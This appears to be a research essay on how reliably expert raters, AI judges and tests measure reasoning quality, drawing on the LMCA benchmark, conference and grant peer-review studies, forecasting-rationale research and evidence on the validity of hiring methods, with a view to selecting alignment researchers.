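The current version of LMCA scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate in their introduction to the Conceptual Reasoning Index that even the best possible judge would reach only about 0.85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the same kind of upper limit for essay-marking software. A program that gave every essay its true score would still disagree with human markers whenever they were wrong.

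According to the formula for unreliability given earlier, a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings equals the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 means a reliability of about 0.72. Roughly 72% of the variation in the ratings comes from something the experts would agree on, and the rest comes from chance or personal opinion.

However, this ceiling accounts only for errors that the experts don't share. If they all accept the same bad argument, their agreement looks like reliability, and a better reasoner who rejects the argument loses marks.

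LMCA makes up 60% of the index. The consistency checks described earlier and a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory make up 20% each. Those two parts don't depend on raters' opinions in the same way, so the estimated ceiling for the whole index, about 91 out of 100, is higher than LMCA's. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

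### Could LMCA test people?

Researchers have used LMCA to evaluate AI models. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 of the objections. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses LMCA to test people. The only human scores available are the raters' own.

Cooper and colleagues compared three of the raters with Cooper's first ratings. The average gap was 0.139 for Caspar Oesterheld, 0.151 for Chi Nguyen and 0.159 for Alexander Kastner, while GPT-5's was between 0.20 and 0.21 on the same objections. Each person's figure came from between 103 and 209 objections. A test with 30 objections would take an applicant between two and a half and seven and a half hours, and each score would still be uncertain by about 0.04 either way, which is twice the difference between the best and worst of these three raters. Ordinary applicants probably differ from each other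 much more than these experts do, so a short test might still separate the strongest from the weakest. Finding out would require trying it on a few hundred people.

The choice of raters is a bigger worry. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, and four of the six people in the agreement test wrote the paper together. An applicant who shares their intuitions about freedom, or their habits of reading, would have an advantage over an equally good reasoner from another tradition. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. A separate panel, perhaps of academic philosophers and lawyers, could check this by rating the same 52 objections and discussing them without contact with the original group.

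Applicants could also do well without following the arguments, by guessing who wrote each objection. AI models wrote many of the weak objections, while the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Raters could not see where an objection came from, but they could often guess. A version for people would need strong and weak objections written in the same style.

LMCA tests only the ability to judge criticisms that somebody else has written. To test how well models write criticisms, one model writes a new objection and another rates it after seeing the scoring guide and several rated objections to the same text. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate. A programme could grade applicants' objections in the same way if it first checked a sample of the ratings against those of human experts. Neither the judging test nor the writing test measures whether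 someone can find a question worth asking.

The LSAT is already a well-established test of one part of the skill. Cooper and colleagues point out that its questions about which claim an argument assumes, or which fact would refute it, are in effect questions about centrality with a yes-or-no answer. They adapted a few of these questions. The LSAT rarely covers subjects like alignment, but its questions have agreed answers and don't need raters.

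### What misled an AI judge

LMCA has also helped researchers find out what makes a judge go wrong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a fairly small AI model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the expert ratings. It compared the model's scores for 100 very weak objections, which the expert had rated 0.1 or less, before and after training.

| Very weak objections | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
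| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by AI models (58) | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people (42) | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model rated both kinds of objection far too highly, especially those written by AI models. It may have given high ratings to fluent, confident writing even when the reasoning was poor. Another possible explanation is that Cooper and colleagues deliberately collected some AI-written objections that AI judges overrated, so these are overrepresented in the dataset.

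The trained model remained better than the untrained one when the researchers reworded the objections, so it hadn't just memorised how bad objections tend to be phrased. It might still have relied on cues that survive rewording, and the aunt's proof shows what one could be. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gave the failed objection 0.9 overall and praised it for finding a hidden "ought" in the first premise. Noticing hidden assumptions is usually a sign of good reasoning, so an objection that appears to expose one sounds strong even if the assumption isn't there.

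Programmes have reason to check whether human markers make the same mistake. Applicants can now use AI to produce fluent objections in seconds, and a marker with fifty to read has little time to work out which ones succeed. A programme could slip a few well-written but unsuccessful objections into each marker's pile and see what marks they get.

People might also be able to train the way the model did. In a longer run of the experiment, the model trained on only 262 objections, and its errors in ranking unseen ones roughly halved. At ten minutes each, a person could rate the same number in about 45 hours, comparing each rating with the experts' before moving on to the next. This would give them the immediate feedback that conceptual work usually lacks. It would also teach them to imitate the experts, including their mistakes, so a fair test would use ratings from a different panel.

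### When two committees review the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested whether its reviewers agree by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each normally with at least three reviewers. The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results.

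| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so the 77% agreement rate overstates how consistent their judgments were. The 2021 figures correspond to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.34. If the conference had accepted only the papers that committees selected for talks, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with three in common.

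Training programmes are often more selective than NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter of submissions. MATS, for example, took 15% of its applicants in 2023. When Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the NeurIPS results for an acceptance rate of 16%, they found that each committee would have rejected 63% of the papers the other accepted. Many applicants to selective programmes are probably accepted or rejected because of who happened to read their application.

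These results also affect how much weight to give to the raters' convergence in LMCA. NeurIPS reviewers read the authors' replies and discuss each paper before settling on final scores, yet the correlation between the two committees barely changed during this stage, from 0.575 to 0.586. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Discussion can evidently increase agreement within a group without bringing its decisions closer to another group's. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes the same pattern in earlier studies of grant panels, where discussion reduced disagreement among the members but didn't make the final scores more reliable. The LMCA raters discussed each objection for far longer than a busy conference committee discusses a paper, and perhaps more carefully, but only a second panel could show whether they were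 getting closer to the truth or just agreeing more with each other.

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting the score $y_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Harshness explained only about 9% of the variation in scores, while personal opinion explained about as much as the shared view of quality.

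Even people who know the work well disagree about its quality. In 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Committees that accepted papers by their number of references would be perfectly consistent but would judge the papers badly. If mistakes are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be useful, because it prevents the same kind of paper from being rejected every time. The same applies to a research field in which a few people choose the newcomers. An applicant with an unusual but sound way of thinking has a better chance with several programmes that disagree than with several that share one standard.

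### Grant proposals

Research proposals resemble the plans of would-be alignment researchers more closely than finished papers do. In 2018 Pier and colleagues imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement among reviewers in either their scores or their written comments. Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score, but that this method varied between reviewers.

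That result is worse than it should be because the set contained only good applications that eventually received funding, which restricted the range of quality. Any programme that compared markers only on its shortlist would have the same problem.

Experts seem to agree more readily on which work is bad than on which is best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Part of this difference arises because reviewers who rate few applications as fundable will agree on most of the rest by chance. Their scores were actually further apart for the poorer applications. Still, a programme can probably trust its markers more when they reject the weakest third of applicants than when they choose between the best ten.

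*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better than pairs with less. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the subject, found slightly more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members. It covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, and the average reliability of the reviews ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across funders. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so removing a few erratic reviewers would hardly help. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured forms would help more, though they expect the gains to be small.

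The European Union's Marie Curie grants are an exception. The experts who scored each proposal, usually three, agreed closely even before they met. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were so good. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, raters' scores will be close together even when they rank the proposals differently, but a programme choosing between applicants needs agreement on the ranking.

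### Adding more raters

Detailed instructions don't by themselves make raters reliable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for good analysis. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can apply those standards consistently. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the arts or humanities and experience of marking essays rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used a lightly adapted version of the agencies' detailed scoring guide, after practising together for two hours until they seemed to share an understanding of it.

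Individually, they were still unreliable. Averaging several people's ratings helped a great deal.

| Number of raters averaged | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging works because one rater's odd opinion tends to cancel out another's. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of about

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

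With $r$ = 0.37 and three raters, this gives 0.64, close to the 0.61 in the table. Hesselberg and colleagues list earlier studies of grant reviewers in which a single rater's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. If a programme had 461 applicants, as MATS did, and six markers spent ten minutes on each, the marking would take 461 hours in total.

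A better scoring guide can improve reliability without adding raters. In the intelligence study, raters agreed poorly on one of the eight criteria, the effective use of visual information, which had little to do with reasoning. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped it, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as from doubling the number of raters.

The raters also complained that the guide made them reward the wrong things. Reports gained marks for separating facts from assumptions under headings, even if they did it badly. A report could score very well without answering the question. An author who gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one who attempted an explanation and got it wrong lost marks. Applicants who knew such a guide would learn to add headings and avoid risks. Averaging fifteen raters doesn't fix this, because all fifteen follow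 the same instructions.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Another way to reduce disagreement is to replace scores with comparative judgement, in which judges choose between two items at a time. Mathematicians ranked proofs consistently with this method. One way to rank the items is to count how often each is chosen.

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested how often raters agree on which of two explanations is better, using 279 written explanations that teams had given for their answers to reasoning problems. Pairs of raters from the public agreed 71% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experts had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning. After reading the explanations, the public took a median of 9 seconds to choose and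 the experts took 14.

If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with the intelligence study's single-rater reliability (0.37) would agree on which of two reports is better only about 62% of the time. This favours comparing work over scoring it, but the studies used different texts and raters, and neither had the same people both score and compare the same work. Some explanations in the later study also supported plainly wrong answers, which makes a choice easier.

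The LMCA raters also agreed well on how to order objections to the same text. Their first ratings, made before any discussion, nearly always gave much the same order as the final average, but the test included too few pairs of objections to measure this precisely.

Asking markers to compare work instead of scoring it removes disagreement caused by harshness, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. But harshness explained only about 9% of the variation in the NeurIPS scores. Most of the noise was personal opinion about particular papers, and a reviewer who undervalues a paper will also undervalue it in a comparison. Comparison also wouldn't have settled the argument about legs and freedom. It probably helps most when markers agree on what quality is but don't know what score to give, as seems to happen in the middle of the LMCA scale.

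The number of possible pairs grows quickly, and forty essays already make 780. Raters can skip most of them by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They compare each new essay with one near the middle of the ranking so far, then with one near the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Forty essays need fewer than 200 comparisons this way, and Marcoci and colleagues found that a method of this kind lost little accuracy. But a single careless choice can put an essay in the wrong half, so it would help to have several raters repeat the process.

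The explanations in this study came from problems with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the raters chose correctly as well as whether they agreed. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, experts preferred its explanation 74% of the time and members of the public 62% of the time. The experts did worst on a probability problem about a stranger who comes from one of two equally large groups. In group A 20% of people have a flying licence, in group B 60% do, and the stranger doesn't have one. Teams had to say how likely it was that the stranger belonged to group A. The answer is 67%, because if each group has 100 people, 80 of the 120 people without a licence are in group A. Few teams got this right, and the experts chose the explanation behind the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

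## Does reasoning that looks good predict being right?

Raters who agree about an argument may all be making the same mistake, and on a conceptual question nobody can look up the answer. Forecasting offers a partial test. Competitors in forecasting tournaments often write a short explanation of their forecast, called a rationale. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can score the forecasts and see whether the rationales that look best accompany the most accurate ones.

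Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, did this with 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They used the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, and left out rationales of fewer than ten words. Half of the rest had 35 words or fewer. In one example, from 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster reasoned that time was running out, the US still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, and Kim Jong Un hadn't shown any willingness to do that.

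The researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning and registered in advance whether they expected each to accompany better forecasts, worse ones or neither. "Statistical reasoning", for instance, means using past cases or data, and "simplification bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simple story. GPT-4o, an AI model, read each question, forecast and rationale and scored every pattern 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to combine the sixty scores into one, weighted to predict accuracy, and tested the combined score on forecasts they hadn't used to set the weights.

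They judged each forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, so that nobody gained by picking easy questions. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with this measure. Among people who had written at least ten rationales in a season, average scores correlated at 0.51 with accuracy over the season. The corresponding correlations for older text-analysis software, which mostly counts kinds of words, were 0.06 and 0.39.

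Of the 23 patterns with a clear link to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 were linked in the predicted direction. Forecasts tended to be worse when the rationale expressed extreme confidence or showed that the forecaster had looked for evidence on only one side, and better when the reasons fitted the forecast. No pattern of analytical reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. But only 19% of rationales contained any statistical reasoning, while 77% contained reasoning about causes.

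### Why the link is stronger for people than for forecasts

A correlation of 0.19 is weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, a forecast with an above-average rationale would have about a 56% chance of being more accurate than average. A forecaster whose rationales were above average overall would have about a 67% chance of being more accurate than average.

Luck explains much of the difference. Suppose every event on a list has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 40%. The first forecaster is exactly right, but gets the worse score on the 40% of questions where the event doesn't happen. The first has about an 85% chance of having the better average score after 25 questions, and about a 97% chance after 100.

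The formula for averaging several raters also works for averaging several questions. If skill accounts for 4% of the variation in scores on one question and luck for the rest, even a perfect measure of skill would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the result. Over 25 independent questions, skill would account for 51% of the variation in people's average scores, and the same measure would have a correlation of 0.71 with those averages, because averaging reduces the effect of luck.

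Besides averaging, effort may explain some of the higher figure, 0.51. The season-long measure rewards people for updating their forecasts, and people who update diligently may also write more careful rationales. Rationale length didn't predict the accuracy of single forecasts, but it had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy over a season.

### What human raters rewarded

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied CHAMPS KNOW, the project's list of forecasting principles. These raters knew the subject well because they had already made forecasts on the same questions. Karvetski and colleagues could compare these ratings with GPT-4o's scores on 5,190 rationales.

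| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good Judgment Project, rated rationales: AI scores | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Good Judgment Project, rated rationales: human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Independent study: AI scores | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Independent study: human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The human ratings in the Good Judgment Project barely predicted whether an individual forecast would be accurate. The gap between people and GPT-4o was much smaller for forecasters than for individual forecasts, and with only 141 forecasters, it could be due to chance.

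Disagreement between raters can't explain the 0.07. Two raters' scores had an average correlation of just 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging that many should give a reliability of about 0.85. The average rating was therefore a quite consistent measure of something other than accuracy. Removing the remaining unreliability would hardly have raised the 0.07.

The ratings largely reflected the length of the rationales. Their correlation with the square root of the word count was 0.62, although length had practically no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. Raters also liked rationales full of facts. Facts were a good sign, but raters gave them too much weight. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was one of the best signs of a bad forecast.

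So the raters broadly knew which features were good and which were bad, but they misjudged how much each one mattered. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much weight raters gave each feature and how much it deserved as a predictor of accuracy, holding the other features constant. The two sets of weights had a correlation of only 0.06.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the humans. GPT-4o's input included the probability that went with each rationale, while the raters saw only the text. Knowing the forecast makes it easier to tell whether the reasons fit it. GPT-4o might also have learned from its training data how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out.

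The independent study removes the second worry, because its questions resolved in the summer of 2025 and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Its participants forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events, and raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Without retraining, the AI scores predicted accuracy nearly as well as before, but for single forecasts the human ratings did slightly better than the AI's. The questions, the raters and the instructions had all changed, so it is hard to say why the human ratings did so much better this time. Rationale length was still the feature most closely related to the human ratings (0.53).

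The safe conclusion is therefore that a panel's ratings can be consistent and still have very little to do with being right, and that the panel won't notice this unless somebody checks. It doesn't follow that people can't judge reasoning, or that an AI model always does it better.

### Weak reasoning is easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by their AI scores and did the same with forecasters. The table shows how much accuracy improved from the lowest group to the highest within each third.

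| Improvement in accuracy within each third | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecasts (Brier score) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A very bad rationale suggests that the forecast is poor, but once a rationale is reasonably good, a higher score is only weak evidence that the forecast is more accurate. This makes sense if a short text reveals blunders more easily than deep knowledge. For example, readers can see that a forecaster ignored every past case, but they may not be able to tell whether a forecaster who mentions past cases chose them brilliantly or just adequately.

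The human ratings in the Good Judgment Project had the same limitation, though in the independent study they still separated good forecasts from better ones. Several other measures of forecasting skill, described below, are also more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. This is a serious limitation for alignment research if most of the progress comes from a few exceptional people.

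One rationale is also too little evidence to judge a person by. Karvetski and colleagues combined many people's forecasts on a question. The combined forecast became more accurate when they chose forecasters whose rationales scored well on average, but improved much less when they chose individual forecasts with good rationales.

### Track records, habits and short tests

The best predictor of someone's accuracy is their past accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues compared several predictors across successive seasons of the tournament.

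| Predictor | Correlation with single forecasts' accuracy | Correlation with forecasters' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| AI scores of rationales | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Length of rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The 0.70 probably overstates the stability of forecasting skill a little, because the measure multiplies people's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, and someone who answers a lot of questions one year will often do so the next. Other estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists figures from 0.36 to 0.75 for tournaments that used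 probability forecasts. The highest comes from splitting each person's questions randomly in two, which gives both halves the same mixture of good and bad periods. Even the lower figures show that forecasting isn't mostly luck, but building a track record takes a long time.

Forecasters' updating habits can be observed before the outcome is known. Someone who moves from 25% to 45% and then down to 9% has made updates of 20 and 36 percentage points, which average 28. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made frequent, small updates. Weaker forecasters tended to make large, infrequent updates or repeat their first number.

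People who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, and a person who starts near the right answer has less reason to move far. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that people should force themselves to take small steps. People who updated often, by contrast, did improve over time. A programme could record how researchers' confidence in a disputed claim changes over several months without knowing whether the claim is true. Small changes might mean that the researchers had considered the main arguments at the start, or just that they weren't paying attention to new ones.

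Short tests are quicker still. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared people's scores on puzzles with known answers to the accuracy of their later forecasts. In a pilot with 170 people recruited on Facebook, the full set of puzzles took about 103 minutes, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy. For a 17-minute selection, the correlation was 0.61. In a second study, with 1,194 people, the correlation for the full set was 0.67.

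One of the most informative puzzles tests whether people treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number. Few applicants to an alignment programme would get that wrong. Merkle and colleagues learned more from the puzzles about weak forecasters than about strong ones, and the correlation would be lower in a more select group. If applicants' puzzle scores were only half as spread out, the formula for range restriction would reduce it from 0.67 to about 0.41. Correlations were lower still among the Good Judgment Project's well-educated volunteers, though these were for single tests. Atanasov and Himmelstein list 0.23 for a test of abstract patterns and 0.15 for questions with tempting wrong answers.

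The most ambitious of these tests takes an hour. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Himmelstein and colleagues, the test explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But a programme that admitted only people who scored in the top quarter would have turned away a third of the superforecasters.

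The test does so well partly because it includes real forecasting questions, which makes it a work sample. But testers have to wait a month or more for those questions to resolve, according to a post on the blog Telling the Future about an earlier version of the test. In that version, the puzzles alone explained about 40% of the variation. The post, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, adds that the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Separating skill from luck takes a track record of about 100 questions.

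### Does any of this apply when there is no answer?

There are good reasons to think that some of this carries over from forecasts to conceptual arguments. The sixty patterns aren't specific to any subject, and the scores worked on new people and new kinds of questions. Ignoring the evidence against a view, or giving reasons that don't support the conclusion, would be as much a fault in an argument about agency as in a forecast about Syria. Skill also seems to extend somewhat beyond questions that researchers can score quickly. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's early study of political experts, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones.

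Good written reasoning may even be a better sign of being right on a conceptual question than on a forecast. A forecaster can reason well and still be wrong because of a secret meeting in Pyongyang that they had no way to know about. When somebody argues that a definition of manipulation is too broad, most of what a reader needs to judge the argument is on the page. The LMCA raters also had some protection against being swayed by length, because they scored an objection's success separately from its dead weight.

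The main argument on the other side is that nobody can check how much each feature of reasoning should count when the question is conceptual. The tournament's raters could tell good features from bad ones, but not how much each mattered. Karvetski and colleagues learned this only because they could compare the forecasts behind 5,190 rationales with what happened. That comparison isn't possible for conceptual questions, so a panel that decides a gap in an argument matters twice as much as a vague definition can't learn from results that it had this backwards. Some of the useful patterns also depend on features that conceptual questions lack, such as a deadline or past cases with known outcomes.

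Raters who never find out whether they were right have even less chance than forecasters to notice that they are rewarding length, so a programme should assume that its own raters may do this until it has checked. I think there is much less reason to grade philosophy using the weights that predicted accurate forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues regard the use of their method outside forecasting as an open question. They also warn that a rationale may be a justification that someone thought of afterwards, or may leave out the real reasons.

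### Partial substitutes for an answer

Researchers can sometimes test part of a conceptual view, though not a definition, by finding related questions that will get clear answers. Kokotajlo describes Tetlock's idea of gathering several precise questions that each bear on a vaguer one. For the claim that safety training won't work on much stronger systems, researchers might predict how well it will work on the next few models.

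#### Checking for consistency

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and a 50% chance that the developers' tests would miss such a goal if it existed. The chance that the system has a hidden goal and the tests miss it must then be 15%. If the researcher says 25% when asked separately, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and we can tell that without knowing anything about the system.

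*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI models that did better on such checks also tended to have better Brier scores. For people, Atanasov and Himmelstein list correlations with forecasting accuracy of 0.39 for a nine-question coherence test and 0.50 for an 18-question version. Those correlations are respectable for a test that can be scored without knowing any outcomes. However, an applicant who knows the test is coming can make their answers coherent by multiplying the probabilities.

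#### Predicting what experts will accept

Forecasting researchers can also score people before a question resolves by measuring how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. This works because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. In a study of 175 forecasters that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, closeness to the crowd on some questions correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on others. It was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones. For AI models, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) found that such scores predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores, but only if the researchers combined the crowd's forecasts in a suitable way, since simple averages could work poorly.

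The equivalent for arguments is to have applicants predict which objections a panel of experts will accept. LMCA could supply the objections and the ratings. But a panel of philosophers lacks the record of correct predictions that gives us some reason to trust the forecasting crowd, so an applicant who reasons better than the panel could still lose marks.

Asking applicants for two numbers can reduce this problem. They would give their own rating of each objection and, separately, predict the panel's average, and only the prediction would count. Someone who thinks an objection deserves 0.9 but correctly predicts that the panel will give it 0.3 has shown they understand how other people see the argument. They can then explain in writing why they disagree. A good prediction is still only evidence that an applicant understands the experts on the panel, and the applicant might manage it by learning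 their tastes.

#### Puzzles with hidden answers

The third substitute is to set problems whose answers the examiners know and the applicants don't. Merkle and colleagues' results are encouraging, since people's scores on puzzles unrelated to world events predicted how well they would forecast such events. For conceptual work, the puzzles could be a mix of sound arguments and arguments with a planted flaw. Nobody has yet shown that people who do well on such puzzles also do good conceptual research.

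Examiners could also include questions with no right answer and see who declines to answer. The evidence on this method conflicts. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which a measure of this kind correlated at 0.46 with forecasting accuracy, but Merkle and colleagues found their version so uninformative that they suggested dropping it.

Disputes that scientists have since settled would make more realistic puzzles than arguments with a planted flaw. Applicants could read the arguments as they stood at the time, in a field obscure enough that they don't know how the dispute ended, and say which side had the better case and how sure they are. Examiners could then check whether they were right. But evidence eventually settled all of these disputes, and the people who judge them best may not be the best at judging disputes that evidence never settles.

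## Which tests predict good research?

Psychologists have compared hiring tests with later job performance for about a century. They have done this much less for researchers, and no published study seems to have done it for alignment researchers. The evidence from ordinary jobs is still useful because it shows which kinds of test tend to work and how easily a study can miss a real link between test scores and performance.

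### Predicting performance in ordinary jobs

For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which made general cognitive ability central to hiring. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared the 1998 figures with revised ones they had published in 2022.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | One setting in ten falls below |
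| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Each estimate is a correlation with overall job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. With the structured interview's correlation of 0.42, a candidate who scores in the top half on the interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half at the job. These figures are for a perfectly reliable measure of performance, so the correlation with supervisors' actual ratings would be lower, at about 0.33 for the structured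 interview.

The figure for cognitive ability has since dropped again, to 0.22 in studies from this century (*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, 2023). One proposed explanation is that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing jobs, and that performance now depends more on working with other people.

Apart from structured interviews, the methods at the top of the revised list mostly test something specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues read this as support for sampling what the job involves rather than measuring general traits. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, which programmes for newcomers are often meant to teach. Asking applicants to critique an unfamiliar argument partly avoids this problem, since they can do it without having read any alignment research.

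The correlations also vary a lot between settings. For structured interviews, the average is 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that some organisations take shortcuts when they design their tests. A programme that writes its interview questions in a hurry shouldn't expect to match the average.

### How selection hides a correlation

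Some of the drop from the 1998 figures comes from newer data. Much of the rest comes from a dispute over how to correct for range restriction. Range restriction can completely hide a correlation when a study includes only people who have already been selected. The invented example below ranks eight applicants by an entrance test and again, three years later, by the quality of their research.

| Applicant | Rank on the test | Rank on later research |
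| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 7 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.76 across all eight. Suppose the programme admits only the top four on the test, A, B, C and D, and never learns how the others do. The correlation among those four is exactly zero, so someone looking only at the programme's records might conclude that the test was useless, even though it picked the four best researchers.

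Psychologists can correct for this if they know how much selection has narrowed the spread of test scores. If $r$ is the correlation among the people hired and $u$ is their standard deviation divided by that of all applicants, then the correlation among all applicants is

$$R = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(1/u^2 - 1)}}$$

Researchers often don't know $u$, so they have borrowed an average from the few studies that report it. Sackett and colleagues object that those studies are unrepresentative. They mostly tested applicants and then followed those who were hired, often partly because of their scores. But about 80% of all the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had hired by other means. Hiring by informal interview, for example, narrows the range of employees' test scores only to the extent that interview performance correlates with test scores.

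The corrected correlation depends a good deal on the choice of $u$. An observed correlation of 0.25 rises to 0.36 if the employees' scores are 67% as spread out as the applicants' (the figure Hunter used for cognitive tests), and to 0.28 if they are 90% as spread out. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for choosing $u$.

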